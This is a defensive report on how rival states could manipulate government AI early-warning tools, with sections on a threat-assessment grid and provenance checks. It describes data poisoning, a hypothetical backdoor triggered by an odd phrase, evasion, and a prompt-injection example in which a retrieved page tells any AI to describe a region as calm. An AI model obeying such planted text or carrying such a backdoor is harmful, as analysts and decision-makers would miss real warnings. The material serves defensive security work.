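# Protecting government AI warning tools from manipulation by rival states

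## What AI warning tools do and where they can be misled

Warning intelligence is intelligence work meant to alert a government to a coming war, coup or other crisis early enough for it to act. A CIA memorandum defines strategic warning as noticing important changes in a threat in good time and getting the message through to policy officials. Tactical warning is narrower and concerns when, where and how a particular attack will happen. A warning tool is an AI system that helps analysts spot a coming crisis or estimate its risk. A state planning a surprise has reason to mislead it.

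Analysts work from indicators, which are observable signs, such as troop movements, that a crisis is more or less likely. Grabo (2002) defines the word more narrowly in *Anticipating Surprise*, a textbook that grew out of some twenty-five years of warning work for the US government. There, an indicator is an item on a watch list, something an adversary would probably do before attacking, and an indication is news that the adversary is doing it. Almost anything can serve as an indication, including a diplomatic note, a call-up of reservists or the absence of something expected.

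Lead time is the interval between the warning and the event, and it can run to weeks or months if a large deployment is under way. Grabo observes that the last days or weeks before a surprise attack may bring fewer indications than the period before them. A tool that gives most weight to the newest data could lower its risk score during that lull.

A tool can fail by raising a false alarm or by giving no warning of a real event (a missed warning). Waiting for certainty doesn't solve the problem. Grabo calls a warning a hypothesis that nobody can confirm or refute until it is too late. Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, uses Pearl Harbor and the 1973 Yom Kippur War to argue that planning around an unambiguous warning invites disaster. This matters for protecting a tool because its users can't check today's warning against the truth and have to judge it largely by how it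 was produced.

### Three kinds of tool

*Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025) sorts existing models by what they predict. It is a joint report of the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) in the United States and the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) in Britain.

Some models compute an instability score for each country, often shown on a heat map and projected years ahead. Their usefulness is doubtful, since few policymakers need a model to predict that Denmark will probably be calmer than Niger in two years. Other models use polls and economic data to forecast the uncertain outcome of an expected event, such as an election. The report's summary table gives these forecasts a window of months, but its text gives one of weeks because the forecasts swing with their input data. This sensitivity also means that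 a rival state can shift a forecast by manipulating the data.

The remaining models are meant to predict where an event will happen, days or at most weeks ahead, by combining satellite images with news and social media. Developers focus them on small areas such as the Taiwan Strait. The models rely on recent public material, which a rival can easily add to, and their short horizon leaves analysts little time to check it. Raven Sentry, which Silicon Valley contractors developed with US special forces to predict Taliban attacks in Afghanistan, is one such model. Balakrishnan and colleagues cite it as a sign of what AI could offer, alongside the company Rhombus Power's reportedly accurate predictions of Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

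The best-documented tool, the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), is public. A project of the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University, it issues monthly forecasts of deaths in armed conflict one to 36 months ahead, according to PRIO's *VIEWS* page. The forecasts cover whole countries and, in Africa and the Middle East, grid cells about 55 km across at the equator. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) reports that intergovernmental organisations and governments include such forecasts in the dashboards that support their decisions.

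In an earlier VIEWS competition to predict changes in the number of deaths, most models scored worse on common measures than a rule that always predicted no change, and even sophisticated models tended to miss outbreaks in places that had been peaceful. For 2026, PRIO projected the most battle deaths in Ukraine, Palestine/Israel, Sudan, Pakistan and Nigeria, where fighting was already under way. Such projections are useful to an aid agency, but a warning officer worries more about new outbreaks.

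Because violence is rare, even a fairly accurate tool can produce more false alarms than correct alerts. Hegre and colleagues count zero deaths in 99% of monthly observations for grid cells. If 100 of 10,000 such observations were violent, a tool that caught 90 of them and wrongly flagged only 5% of the quiet ones would produce 90 correct alerts and 495 false alarms, so about 15% of its alerts would be right. Raising the threshold for an alert reduces false alarms but increases missed warnings. Average forecasts can also mislead, because a forecast of 1.2 deaths could describe a place where one or two deaths are nearly certain or a place with a 1% chance of 120. Hegre and colleagues therefore asked competitors for the full range of possible outcomes and their probabilities.

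As of April 2025, Balakrishnan and colleagues found no AI system that could consistently and accurately predict geopolitical flashpoints or their consequences. This was mainly because wars and coups are rare and poorly recorded, and because the decision to start one is often known only to a single leader, who may be acting on impulse. They saw more promise in tracking indicators and in laying out scenarios just after a shock. AI models have improved greatly since then. Stronger models can learn more from the existing records, but they are still limited by the gaps in them.

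Even so, agencies are adopting AI quickly. *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) describes a June 2026 presidential memorandum directing US intelligence agencies to buy AI faster, and a reorganisation of the National Security Agency that includes a new AI centre. *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports CIA director John Ratcliffe's argument that the agency could not wait for a risk-free approach because none exists. These plans cover AI across the agencies' work and concern warning only incidentally. *AI and Military Decision-Making* (RSIS, 2026) describes AI as a growing part of military warning systems and raises the concern that warnings will arrive faster than anyone can understand them. Its example is China's May 2024 exercise around Taiwan, which governments in the region watched for signs of escalation.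 Even without any intent to deceive, an exercise gives a warning tool many of the same indicators as an attack.

### One report from source to decision-maker

In *AI and expertise*, an essay for the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, Martin describes decision-makers as delegating the work of observing and interpreting events to an intelligence service. When the service uses a warning tool, it delegates part of that work to software. To see how this chain of delegation works, suppose a small news site in a border province of a rival state reports that the army has opened a field hospital beside a rail junction.

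When a warning tool reads a local news story about a field hospital near a border, its sources are the reporter and the hospital itself. Such hospitals are an indicator because armies set them up when they expect casualties. A rival could plant a story about a hospital that doesn't exist, or stage one with empty tents and a few ambulances. It could also withhold evidence of a real hospital by moving the equipment at night and ordering the news site not to publish. These are all forms of input tampering, which means planting, altering, withholding or staging what the tool takes in while it is running. None requires access to the agency's computers.

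The practice is much older than AI. Nick Starck, David Bierbrauer and Paul Maxwell, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, describe Operation Quicksilver, in which the Allies invented an army under General Patton so that Germany would defend the wrong stretch of coast. They compare it to corrupting a model's training data. It resembles input tampering at least as closely, since the Allies gave the Germans false evidence without changing how they interpreted evidence.

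Next, an agency, or a company that sells it data, collects the news item by copying it from the web. This is open-source intelligence, which is drawn from public or purchasable material such as news, social media and commercial satellite images. A rival that recognised the collector's software could show it a different page from the one human readers see. A rival inside the collection system could rewrite or delete the copy.

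Intruders can reach such systems. Backus and Miller (2026), in *CIA hacked in cybersecurity breech*, relay reports of a break-in to an unclassified network that the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence use to analyse public information. Starks (2026), in *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI*, confirmed the incident with a source who considered no other systems at risk. The reports concern exposed information and give no sign that the intruders altered anything. The intruders' identity was unclear.

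During ingestion, software translates the item, attaches a place and a date, removes duplicates and files the result. A changed date would make the hospital look like a leftover from last year's floods. Damage to the item's provenance, the record of where it came from and how it has been handled since, is harder to notice. Without that record, twelve reposts of one planted story can look like twelve independent sources.

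Attackers have more options against the model itself, and some of them date from long before the hospital story. Data poisoning is corrupting the data a model learns from so that it later behaves as the attacker wants. In a hypothetical example from the Modern War Institute, a state paints red stars on its armoured vehicles in peacetime, knowing that a rival is photographing them to train a recognition system, and the system learns to look for the star. In wartime the state leaves the stars off its own vehicles so that they escape notice, and paints them on civilian ones. A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model that appears only when a particular trigger is present. A backdoor in the warning tool might make any report containing a particular odd phrase score zero, while every other report scored normally and the tool passed its routine tests.

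Other attacks leave the model unchanged and alter its input. Researchers have added colour changes too faint for a person to see to a photograph of a panda, and an image classifier then labelled it a gibbon with high confidence. The Modern War Institute article calls this evasion, which means tampering with an input to exploit how a model classifies things.

Language models are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone places text in material the model reads and the model treats it as an instruction. This can happen because instructions and evidence both reach the model as text. Many warning tools could use retrieval, which means looking up documents when a user asks a question and giving them to a language model to answer from. If a retrieved page about a hospital contains a line telling any AI system to describe the region as calm, the model may follow it.

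Output tampering means changing a tool's score, text, alert or settings before the result reaches the person who relies on it. Suppose the model correctly raises the province's risk score from 0.2 to 0.6 and adds a short paragraph citing the hospital. An intruder could change the score back to 0.2. Raising the alert threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 would attract less attention, because the score would still be correct and no alert would be sent. A rival that can see the tool's outputs can also rehearse by trying different inputs and seeing how the score changes.

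The analyst then looks for a second source, but a rival that planted the first story may have planted another. Balakrishnan and colleagues insist that people will always have to validate information and know where it came from. They also hope to save staff time by bringing people in later in the process. These aims conflict because an analyst who joins at the end sees the model's account of the hospital before the news item, and may never see the item.

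The last link is the briefing to the decision-maker. A rival can tamper with it simply by delaying it. In Grabo's view, a warning doesn't exist until the policymaker has received it, so a correct alert delayed two days by a disrupted message system counts as a missed warning.

### Telling tampering from ordinary failure

Suppose instead that the score had stayed at 0.2. The analyst would see the same number whichever of four causes was responsible. The rival may have suppressed the story. The translation software may have made an ordinary error by turning "field hospital" into "rural clinic". The data may have been stale because the latest satellite image was three weeks old. Or the model may have been biased, giving little weight to signs from this region because it learned mostly from wars in others.

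Warning tools make mistakes even without enemy interference. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) compares forecasts with events on the Kenya–Somalia border in the first half of 2023. VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 grid cells, and another model predicted this for 8 cells, but only 7 cells passed that threshold. VIEWS had largely spread the previous year's violence over the neighbouring cells. Such an error would help a state that wanted analysts to stop trusting alerts from that border, but nothing in the episode suggests that a state was involved.

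Ordinary errors occur where the data happen to be thin, while an attacker chooses the place and the week in which a wrong answer does the most damage. An adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and changes method to get round it, also reacts to repairs. A good average record is therefore weak evidence of safety, because a tool can be right for years and wrong on the day a rival has prepared for. The usual checks still matter, since bias, robustness and source validation are questions for AI as much as for traditional sources (CETaS, 2024), but they don't establish whether anyone was interfering.

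Balakrishnan and colleagues propose to build better tools in three phases, each of which would give a rival more opportunities to manipulate them. Phase 1 gathers and standardises data on conflicts, including unusual sources such as leaked documents and dating apps, which can reveal where soldiers are. Fake dating profiles are easy to create, and the researchers cite a news report that Russia and Ukraine use them to trick each other's troops. Phase 2 sets up a suite of government and commercial models, so that analysts can compare their outputs, and retrains them continually. Each supplier and each round of retraining gives a rival another opportunity to tamper with the models. Phase 3 would merge everything into one simulation, run thousands of times and partly on synthetic data. The researchers acknowledge that the more datasets a system combines, the harder it is to trace and validate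 what is in it.

The report calls validating data and identifying what has been "intentionally hidden, poisoned, or corrupted" a critical technical challenge of Phase 1. Its concrete suggestions, which partly address the problem, are to document each model's limits and assumptions, develop better measures of where datasets come from, and store data on air-gapped systems, which have no connection to outside networks. An air gap keeps intruders out, but the planted hospital story would still enter the system along with the genuine news. The report also recommends "rigorous safeguards" and asks that regulations, ethical guidelines and technical standards evolve to reduce vulnerabilities. It doesn't specify the standards, or how much tampering a tool should withstand before an agency relies on it.

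## Deciding which rivals and methods to defend against

Before an agency can decide how much tampering a warning tool should withstand, it has to work out who would tamper with it, what they would gain and how they would get in. A threat assessment covers these questions and ranks the possibilities, since no agency has the resources to guard against all of them equally. A simple way to start is to draw a grid with a rival's possible aims along one side and its possible levels of access along the other.

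### Aims and access

A rival preparing to attack wants the tool to give no warning, and it must keep anyone from noticing that something is wrong. At other times it may prefer a false alarm, because mobilising in response is expensive, can send troops to the wrong place and may look like aggression to other countries. A rival can also shift assessments over months or years until the tool rates a military build-up as normal. Or it can cause visible errors so that analysts stop trusting the tool and ignore a correct alert.

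Tampering that shifts scores gradually is particularly hard to catch. If it lowers the score for a given set of indicators by 0.01 a month, a situation that once scored 0.60 will score 0.36 after two years, well below an alert threshold of 0.5. No single month's change would have attracted attention. *Poisoned Wells Before The War*, a legal analysis published by the Lieber Institute at West Point, contrasts data poisoning with ordinary sabotage. Wrecking a bridge or spoiling fuel usually has an obvious effect soon afterwards, so a government at least knows that something has happened, whereas poisoned data may have no visible effect until the tool fails.

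A rival's access matters as much as its motive. A rival with only public information can publish, stage and conceal things, but can't access the agency's systems. A rival with supplier access has compromised or already controls a company that sells the agency data, images or models. An insider is an employee or contractor with a legitimate account, who may also know which alerts analysts check. A network intruder gets in from outside, for example through a software flaw or a stolen password.

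A rival can also combine these methods. An intruder who only reads files could learn which websites the tool collects and which indicators it weights most. The rival would then know what to stage and could mislead the tool using only public material.

### A grid for one border tool

Suppose a country has a contested border with a larger neighbour. Its warning tool collects news and social media from the neighbour's side, along with satellite images bought from one company, and uses a licensed language model to produce a daily risk score from 0 to 1. The tool alerts analysts when the score reaches 0.5. About thirty employees and contractors can change its settings.

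The table gives one method for each combination of aim and access, with ratings from 1 (low) to 3 (high). Likelihood means the chance that the neighbour tries the method in the coming year, and cost means the cost to the neighbour. Harm depends mostly on the aim, so each row has one harm rating.

| Aim | Public information only | Supplier | Insider | Network intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide an attack (harm 3) | Move troops at night and silence local media (likelihood 3, cost 2) | Put a backdoor in the licensed model (likelihood 1, cost 3) | Raise the alert threshold (likelihood 1, cost 3) | Lower the score on the night of the attack (likelihood 2, cost 2) |
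| Provoke a false alarm (harm 2) | Stage a field hospital and post convoy videos (likelihood 2, cost 1) | Add tanks to satellite images (likelihood 1, cost 3) | Mark false reports as verified (likelihood 1, cost 3) | Insert invented reports (likelihood 1, cost 2) |
| Tilt assessments slowly (harm 2) | Repeat exercises until build-ups look routine (likelihood 3, cost 1) | Mislabel some of the training data (likelihood 2, cost 2) | Record past clashes as accidents (likelihood 1, cost 3) | Alter a few stored records each month (likelihood 2, cost 3) |
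| Destroy trust in the tool (harm 1) | Cause false alarms and ridicule them (likelihood 2, cost 1) | Leak proof of a supplier's careless work (likelihood 1, cost 2) | Leak the tool's record of errors (likelihood 1, cost 2) | Break in and leave obvious traces (likelihood 2, cost 2) |

These ratings are illustrative judgements, and each needs a reason that someone else can dispute. Repeating exercises has the lowest cost rating because armies hold exercises anyway. Using an insider has a high cost rating because a spy caught changing settings can no longer steal secrets. Destroying trust has the lowest harm rating because an agency that loses the tool is back where it was before it bought one. An agency that has since let go of the analysts who did the work by hand should rate that harm higher.

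Multiplying likelihood by harm gives a rough order of priority. Hiding an attack with public methods scores 9. Repeated exercises and an intruder lowering the score on the night of the attack both score 6, and the exercises rank higher because they are cheaper. A staged false alarm comes next, with a score of 4 and a low cost. Cost only breaks ties, because the likelihood rating already reflects that rivals are more likely to try cheap methods.

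Three of these top four methods don't require access to the agency's computers, so an agency that spent its whole security budget on keeping intruders out would not reduce most of its biggest risks.

A score of 6 doesn't mean twice the danger of a 3, and a small change in judgement can double a score. If the agency rated the likelihood of a corrupt insider changing the threshold at 2 instead of 1, that method's score would rise from 3 to 6. A backdoor scores only 3 because it is hard to insert, yet it could block a warning when it is most needed. The agency should therefore review every method in the top row, whatever its score.

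It should also repeat the exercise after each major new defence, since an adaptive attacker will move to a weaker spot. It needs a separate grid for each rival. The neighbour in this example controls the ground and can stage a field hospital on it. A distant power may have better hackers but no troops to move. A third state or an armed group might want a false alarm to set the two neighbours against each other.

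### What rivals write

The likelihood ratings need evidence, and published doctrine is the easiest to find. It is weak evidence, because an article takes almost no effort to write and military journals print many ideas that no army adopts. It is mainly useful for showing which methods a rival's officers know about and consider legitimate.

China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), discusses such attacks openly in its newspaper. A writer in PLA Daily (2020) said it was normal in war to break into and damage a potential enemy's systems, and warned that AI algorithms based on big data were still fragile when fed poisoned data. The article listed risks for PLA planners to take seriously, so the warning applied to China's own systems too.

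A year later an article in PLA Daily (2021) predicted that data deception would spread from people to machines. It used the Normandy landings as an example. The Allies sent two reconnaissance aircraft to Calais for each one they sent to Normandy, and dropped two tonnes of bombs on Calais for each tonne they dropped on Normandy. A tool that counted flights and bombs would have predicted a landing at Calais, and collecting more of the same data would only have increased its confidence. This article was also partly defensive, and advised gathering data from many sources and verifying it repeatedly.

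The PLA's published "counter-AI" doctrine is more openly offensive. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* summarises a May 2025 PLA Daily article that divides the enemy's AI into three targets (data, algorithms and computing power) and recommends attacking all of them at once. CNA (2021), a US research organisation, had already found that Chinese writers stressed the same three as important to AI-enabled warfare.

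Attacks on data include feeding the enemy junk or corrupted examples, changing how vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors, and even imitating the vibration of another vehicle's engine. Most of these attacks belong in the public-information column of the grid, because the tool collects the false evidence itself. Corrupted training examples could also arrive through a supplier.

Attacks on algorithms use inputs designed to exploit a model's weak points, disturb the reward signals that guide it or send it on fruitless searches. They are easier if the rival knows which model the agency uses and can practise on a copy.

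Attacks on computing power range from destroying data centres to filling the airwaves with more noise than the enemy's computers can process. The border tool could face a milder version if someone posted a hundred thousand convoy videos in one evening. The tool might judge every video correctly but still issue its warning too late.

Defense One also cites a 2024 study in which PLA researchers list data pollution, backdoors and manipulated inputs as techniques. The study shows that the researchers know about backdoors, but not that they could insert one into a particular agency's model. A likelihood score of 1 is defensible for a model from a well-vetted supplier, but an agency that downloaded a free model of uncertain origin would have reason to choose 2.

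Much of this doctrine concerns radar, drones and artillery on a battlefield, but a warning tool also analyzes newspapers and social media in peacetime. *Artificial Eyes*, a study by the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, is more relevant to that problem. It describes a November 2023 article in which researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Science warned that technological competitors could use fake documents and deepfakes (realistic AI-made video, images or audio) to mislead Chinese intelligence. Recorded Future infers that Chinese counterintelligence could do the same to Western analysts. That inference is reasonable, but it concerns only what China could do, and the company cautions that such writings don't necessarily represent official policy.

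Some of the evidence on Russia and Iran is indirect. *The Data Is the Target* (Probasco, 2026) lists Russia, China and Israel among the states adopting AI systems that support military decisions, and cites reports that Iran has used commercial models to find and target US bases. A state that runs such systems learns how they fail, but that doesn't show that it plans to corrupt another state's systems. The Pravda network of pro-Russian websites, which the section on planted documents covers, is more relevant evidence on Russia.

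Some proposals would also use data poisoning against Western countries' rivals. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) proposes that the United States secretly poison its adversaries' AI data, and 張's *A Study of the Transformation in PLA Wargaming* urges Taiwan's navy to use polluted data and decoys against the PLA's AI. These are individual authors' proposals, but a non-aligned country that runs a warning tool would be unwise to list only one camp as a threat.

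### What rivals buy and rehearse

Purchases are better evidence than articles because someone has set money aside. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is the largest relevant study. It examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids from companies that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024.

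One request was for a deepfake system that would gather public video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages into a "fake sample library". Users could search the library by keyword or description, replace the faces and heads of people in videos, and generate artificial scenes with sound. A system like this would make it easier to trigger false alarms in the border tool. It could put a general's face into a video from the front, or generate a scene of a convoy that never existed.

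Another request was for a platform to simulate how information and opinion spread through online social networks. A planner could use it to decide where to plant a story so that it would resurface in several apparently independent places. Other PLA buyers wanted software to detect deepfakes, specifying four detection models and three test datasets. The software would be a sensible defence, but it would also let the PLA check whether its own fakes were likely to escape detection.

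The PLA also wants its own warning tools. Probasco and colleagues describe requests for systems to forecast unrest, political friction and natural disasters from press reports, online posts and commercial data. One request was for software to tabulate when, where and how events happened and predict how they would develop. If the PLA gets such a system working, its officers could test planted stories on it before using them against another country's tool. The study contains no evidence that they have done so.

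Probasco and colleagues describe no request for anything that would poison another state's AI. This is only slightly reassuring, because their data exclude classified documents and such a request would probably be secret.

The researchers also didn't count requests by technique or military task, since many were vague or covered several, so the study doesn't show whether deepfakes are a major programme or a side interest. They used a language model to find and translate the requests, then reviewed many of the relevant ones by hand. The original documents are no longer online and the researchers don't cite them, so outsiders can't easily check the findings. The budgets were mostly small and the deadlines were often three to six months, which suggests the projects were experiments. The requests don't show whether the products worked or whether the PLA adopted them.

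Some equipment for physical deception is already on the market. Defense One reports that a Chinese company advertises full-size inflatable radar vehicles with remote-controlled moving parts. Other companies sell camouflage, radar reflectors and devices that imitate a vehicle's signature. Chinese technology firms also sell software that generates test cases to fool AI models. They market it as protection, but an attacker could use it to practice attacks.

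The most striking rehearsal is an undated exercise that Defense One describes at Zhurihe, a training ground in the Gobi Desert. The Blue Force, which had AI-assisted targeting, fired on what looked like the Red Force's artillery and appeared to destroy it. As Blue began moving to avoid return fire, the controllers stopped the exercise and announced that Red had already destroyed more than half of Blue's firing units. The Red commander had spread out decoy guns and imitated the signatures of real units, and Blue had revealed its own positions by firing on the decoys.

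The exercise is good evidence that the PLA practises deceiving AI-assisted systems, but weaker evidence about warning tools. Blue had to identify guns in a single engagement, whereas a warning tool's assessment develops over days or weeks and can draw on other sources. The account also does not show how much the AI contributed to the mistake, since good decoys might have fooled human observers as well.

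One part of the exercise does apply to warning. Blue gave Red information by responding to the decoys, and a country could do the same by responding to a false alarm on its border. If it rushed out its reserves, the neighbour would see where they assembled and how long they took. The neighbour could therefore have a motive to provoke a false alarm even when it plans no attack, which is one reason to give the staged field hospital a likelihood of 2.

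PLA units also practise resisting deception. In August 2023 an air force drone regiment mixed real and fake targets so its pilots had to tell them apart. Defense One also reports calls in PLA Daily for exercises in which commanders learn to recognise and override bad advice from their own AI.

### What has happened

The most relevant recent incident is the November 2026 break-in to the open-source analysis system that the CIA shares with the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). It also affected the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses maps and satellite images, according to The Straits Times' *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report of 24 November. Agencies can combine open-source material with other sources in their assessments. A warning tool could easily depend on a system like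 this one, though none of the officials quoted called it a warning tool.

Public reports still describe only exposed information, not altered data. People familiar with the breach told the newspaper that classified material was safe but that it was unclear exactly what the intruders had obtained. A source in *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked* (DiMolfetta, 2026) considered the disruption resolved.

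The lack of reports of altered data doesn't prove that the data are intact. To confirm that they are, the agencies would have to compare their records with copies the intruders couldn't have reached, and officials haven't publicly mentioned doing so. Even if the intruders changed nothing, the breach could help a rival if it exposed the list of sources the system collects, though nobody has reported that it did.

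Attribution is also unsettled, although early signs pointed to China. IANS's *China-linked hackers likely breached CIA, FBI systems with AI tool* (2026) relays a later New York Times report on the investigation. According to that report, by 4 December unnamed US officials were "more confident" that hackers affiliated with China had carried out this breach and others at the FBI and the Agriculture Department. No affected agency had publicly named a culprit by that evening. A Chinese embassy spokesman objected to "the use of cybersecurity issues to smear China".

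One early sign was the intruders' apparent use of Artex, an AI hacking tool that a Chinese engineer released in July 2026 for defensive purposes. This is weak evidence by itself, because anyone could download Artex and Microsoft has found both state-sponsored and criminal groups using it. The officials may have better evidence, but they haven't published it.

How Artex works also affects the grid. According to *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026), it uses AI agents to automate steps people once carried out, and typically bombards a target with attacks on known flaws that the owner hasn't fixed. Microsoft found that it can go from scouting a network to lasting, high-level access within minutes. Joe Lin, who runs a US company that builds offensive cyber tools, told reporters that this speed reduces stealth and depth.

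An intruder who wants to change a score on the night of an attack needs speed far more than long-term secrecy. One who alters a few records each month has to stay hidden, so an easily detected tool is a poor choice, but quieter methods exist. *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies* (Kapko, 2026) reports that hackers funded by the Chinese government went undetected in highly sensitive networks for more than eight years. That would be ample time to skew scores gradually, although the operation was espionage. Together, the two cases support a likelihood of 2 for both methods, with a higher cost for the slow one.

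As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of one state corrupting another state's AI warning tool, though commentators sometimes give a different impression. Researchers have demonstrated many attacks on AI systems in general, and in The Cipher Brief a former official who led the CIA's digital transformation describes such attacks as "not theoretical". For intelligence analysis, however, the official asks readers to "imagine a scenario" and gives no actual case.

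The lack of a confirmed case is only modest reassurance. An agency that discovered tampering would have good reason to keep it secret, and successful gradual manipulation would look like ordinary error. It is well documented that states deceive each other's analysts and break into each other's networks. The likelihood ratings in the grid are based on the assumption that a state able to do both would also use these skills against a tool it considered worth manipulating. This is sensible for planning, but an agency should record that it is an assumption.

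### Turning the ranking into requirements

The agency can now write testable requirements for what its tool has to withstand. For staged evidence, it might require that a rival with twenty false local accounts and one week can't move the score by more than 0.1 before an analyst has read the reports behind the change. For repeated exercises, the tenth build-up in two years should score the same as the first if the same units, fuel and medical supplies are present. For an intruder with one night on the server, it might require that any change to a score show up on a second system the intruder can't reach.

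These numbers are only examples, and the right ones depend on how many false alarms the agency can tolerate. The agency should note next to each requirement the evidence behind it and what would change the rating. For instance, if investigators found that the November intruders had altered records, the likelihood of tampering through a network intrusion should go up to 3. The assessment should also list the methods the agency has decided not to defend against, so that the people who rely on the tool know about them.

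## Checking reports, images and sensor data before the tool uses them

An agency can limit how far twenty false accounts move a score only if it checks their posts before the model scores them. The natural point for these checks is ingestion, when software prepares each item for the model. The agency can record where items came from, verify any digital signatures, trace copies to a common origin, compare different sensors, rate sources and hold back whatever remains doubtful. The order matters because later checks use the results of earlier ones. For example, the agency can't tell which of two similar stories came first unless it has a record of when each appeared.

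*Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, concludes that no single layer of defence reliably keeps corrupted data out. It recommends the more modest aim of knowing where data came from, how far to trust it and what to do when that trust breaks down.

### Recording where an item came from

For the story about the field hospital, a provenance record would contain the web address, the time of collection, the original page and photographs, and every later step, such as translation. The software would also calculate a hash of each file, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters one letter of the file. If the agency keeps the hashes on a separate system, it can check whether an intruder has rewritten the stored copies.

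Satellite images usually come with more detail. According to SpaceNews' *Do AI tools undermine trust in geospatial imagery?*, established operators supply the sensor's name, the time and place of capture, and the chain of custody from order to delivery. Software can compare these details with the satellite's published orbit. If the satellite was over Brazil at the stated time, the image of the border is fake or mislabeled. The check is easy to run, but a careful forger can also look up the orbit and choose a capture time that fits it.

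Buying only from trusted vendors, as industry executives advise, is sensible but not enough. The Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026) mentions that a Dutch company once sold the federation a doctored image of Volkel Air Base in the Netherlands. The invoice and delivery record for such an image would show nothing wrong. The European Space Agency describes a project that would trace every organisation that handled a satellite image and rate each one's trustworthiness from background checks and certifications. This would help an agency that buys through resellers, provided every company in the chain agrees to disclose what it did.

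An item can also be false even when its provenance record is complete and correct. In November 2025 someone made an unauthorised change to the Ukraine war map published by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington think tank. The map briefly showed a Russian advance in the town of Myrnohrad that hadn't happened. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* reported that the change coincided with the settlement of a bet on Polymarket, a betting site that used the map to decide whether Russia had taken the town. Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* reported that users had staked $1.3 million in that market.

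The Institute for the Study of War's *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025) confirms the edit but doesn't mention betting. ISW removed a researcher's name from its website on 18 November, and an unnamed source told Responsible Statecraft that the institute had fired him. ISW didn't confirm the firing, so the motive remains unproven. The timing is also unclear, because 404 Media placed the false advance just before 10:48 UTC on 15 November, while ISW dated the edit to the following night in Washington, about half a day later.

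Nothing suggests that a state was involved, but a state could bribe an employee as easily as a gambler could. A warning tool that copied the map at the wrong moment would have recorded a false advance, even though it logged the correct website and time. Collecting the page again the next day would have exposed the change. ISW now posts a note while it is editing the map and another when the day's version is final, so a collector could wait for the second note. Waiting would delay collection by several hours, which matters little for a monthly forecast but could matter a great deal just before an attack.

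### Verifying signatures

A digital signature protects a file from the moment of signing. The signer calculates the file's hash and encrypts it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can decrypt that hash and compare it with a new hash of the file. If the hashes differ, someone has changed the file or the signature.

Content Credentials apply this idea to photographs, video, sound and text. They are signed records of who made an item, with what equipment and how it was later edited, in a format set by an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). *Content Credentials* (2025), by the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its British, Canadian and Australian counterparts, recommends them but notes that they are voluntary, that they are most mature for images and least tested for text, and that many websites and programs strip them out. A hidden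 watermark and a searchable fingerprint of the image make it possible to recover a lost credential.

For the border tool, then, a missing credential proves very little. The people most likely to film a convoy are residents with ordinary phones, some of whom have good reason to hide their identity. If the tool rejected unsigned videos, it would discard much of the best evidence. But a valid credential from a known news agency is good evidence that the picture came from that agency unaltered.

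Signing equipment can mistakenly certify a fake image. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes how the photographer Adam Horshack put an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane into Nikon's raw file format, then used a Nikon camera's multiple-exposure mode to get it signed as a genuine photograph. Nikon suspended the signing service and revoked the certificates. However, the available checking tools didn't look for revoked certificates by default, so they continued to accept the picture. When Horshack turned that check on, they rejected it.

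Content Credentials work on air-gapped systems because an agency can copy the certificates onto its closed network. But the agency must also keep copying over the list of revoked certificates, or the network will go on accepting forgeries signed with them.

On a satellite, the best place to sign an image is next to the camera. In *On Trusting Third-party Satellite Data*, a 2022 paper from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, Crosby and Brenning propose a sealed device that reads the raw image straight from the sensor. The device adds the time, location and orientation from its own instruments and signs all of it before the data reaches the satellite's main computer. It also includes the hash of the previous image in each new one, so if an operator deleted a picture showing tanks, there would be a visible break in the chain.

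The main practical difficulty is that raw satellite images need correction before most people can use them, and any correction invalidates the signature. Either the device would have to correct the images before signing them, or the agency would have to correct them after checking the signature. The device also has to be on the satellite at launch, so it can't protect images from satellites already in orbit.

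### Fake satellite images and the software that looks for them

Most images arrive unsigned, so agencies also need ways to recognise fakes. The problem has grown quickly. In 2024, *Satellite image manipulation detection in generative AI era* (Chapman, Tewkesbury and colleagues) reported that the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency had acknowledged malicious AI edits of satellite images, but that these weren't yet widespread.

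In May 2025, false images circulated on both sides of the fighting between India and Pakistan. An Indian account posted an AI-altered picture of a damaged hangar at Pakistan's Bholari airbase. NDTV (2025), an Indian broadcaster, reported on a hazy image that supposedly showed bomb damage at Srinagar airport, although clear images from several days showed no change. Someone may simply have misread the hazy image.

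In the best-documented case, from the 2026 US-Israeli war with Iran, the Tehran Times, a newspaper aligned with the Iranian state, posted two images that supposedly showed an American radar in Qatar before and after its destruction. *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation* (Chopra, 2026) reports that researchers traced them to a Google Earth picture of a US base in Bahrain. A row of cars was in identical positions in the genuine and altered pictures. *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* (AAP, 2026) adds that Google's detector found SynthID, a hidden watermark in the output of the company's AI tools.

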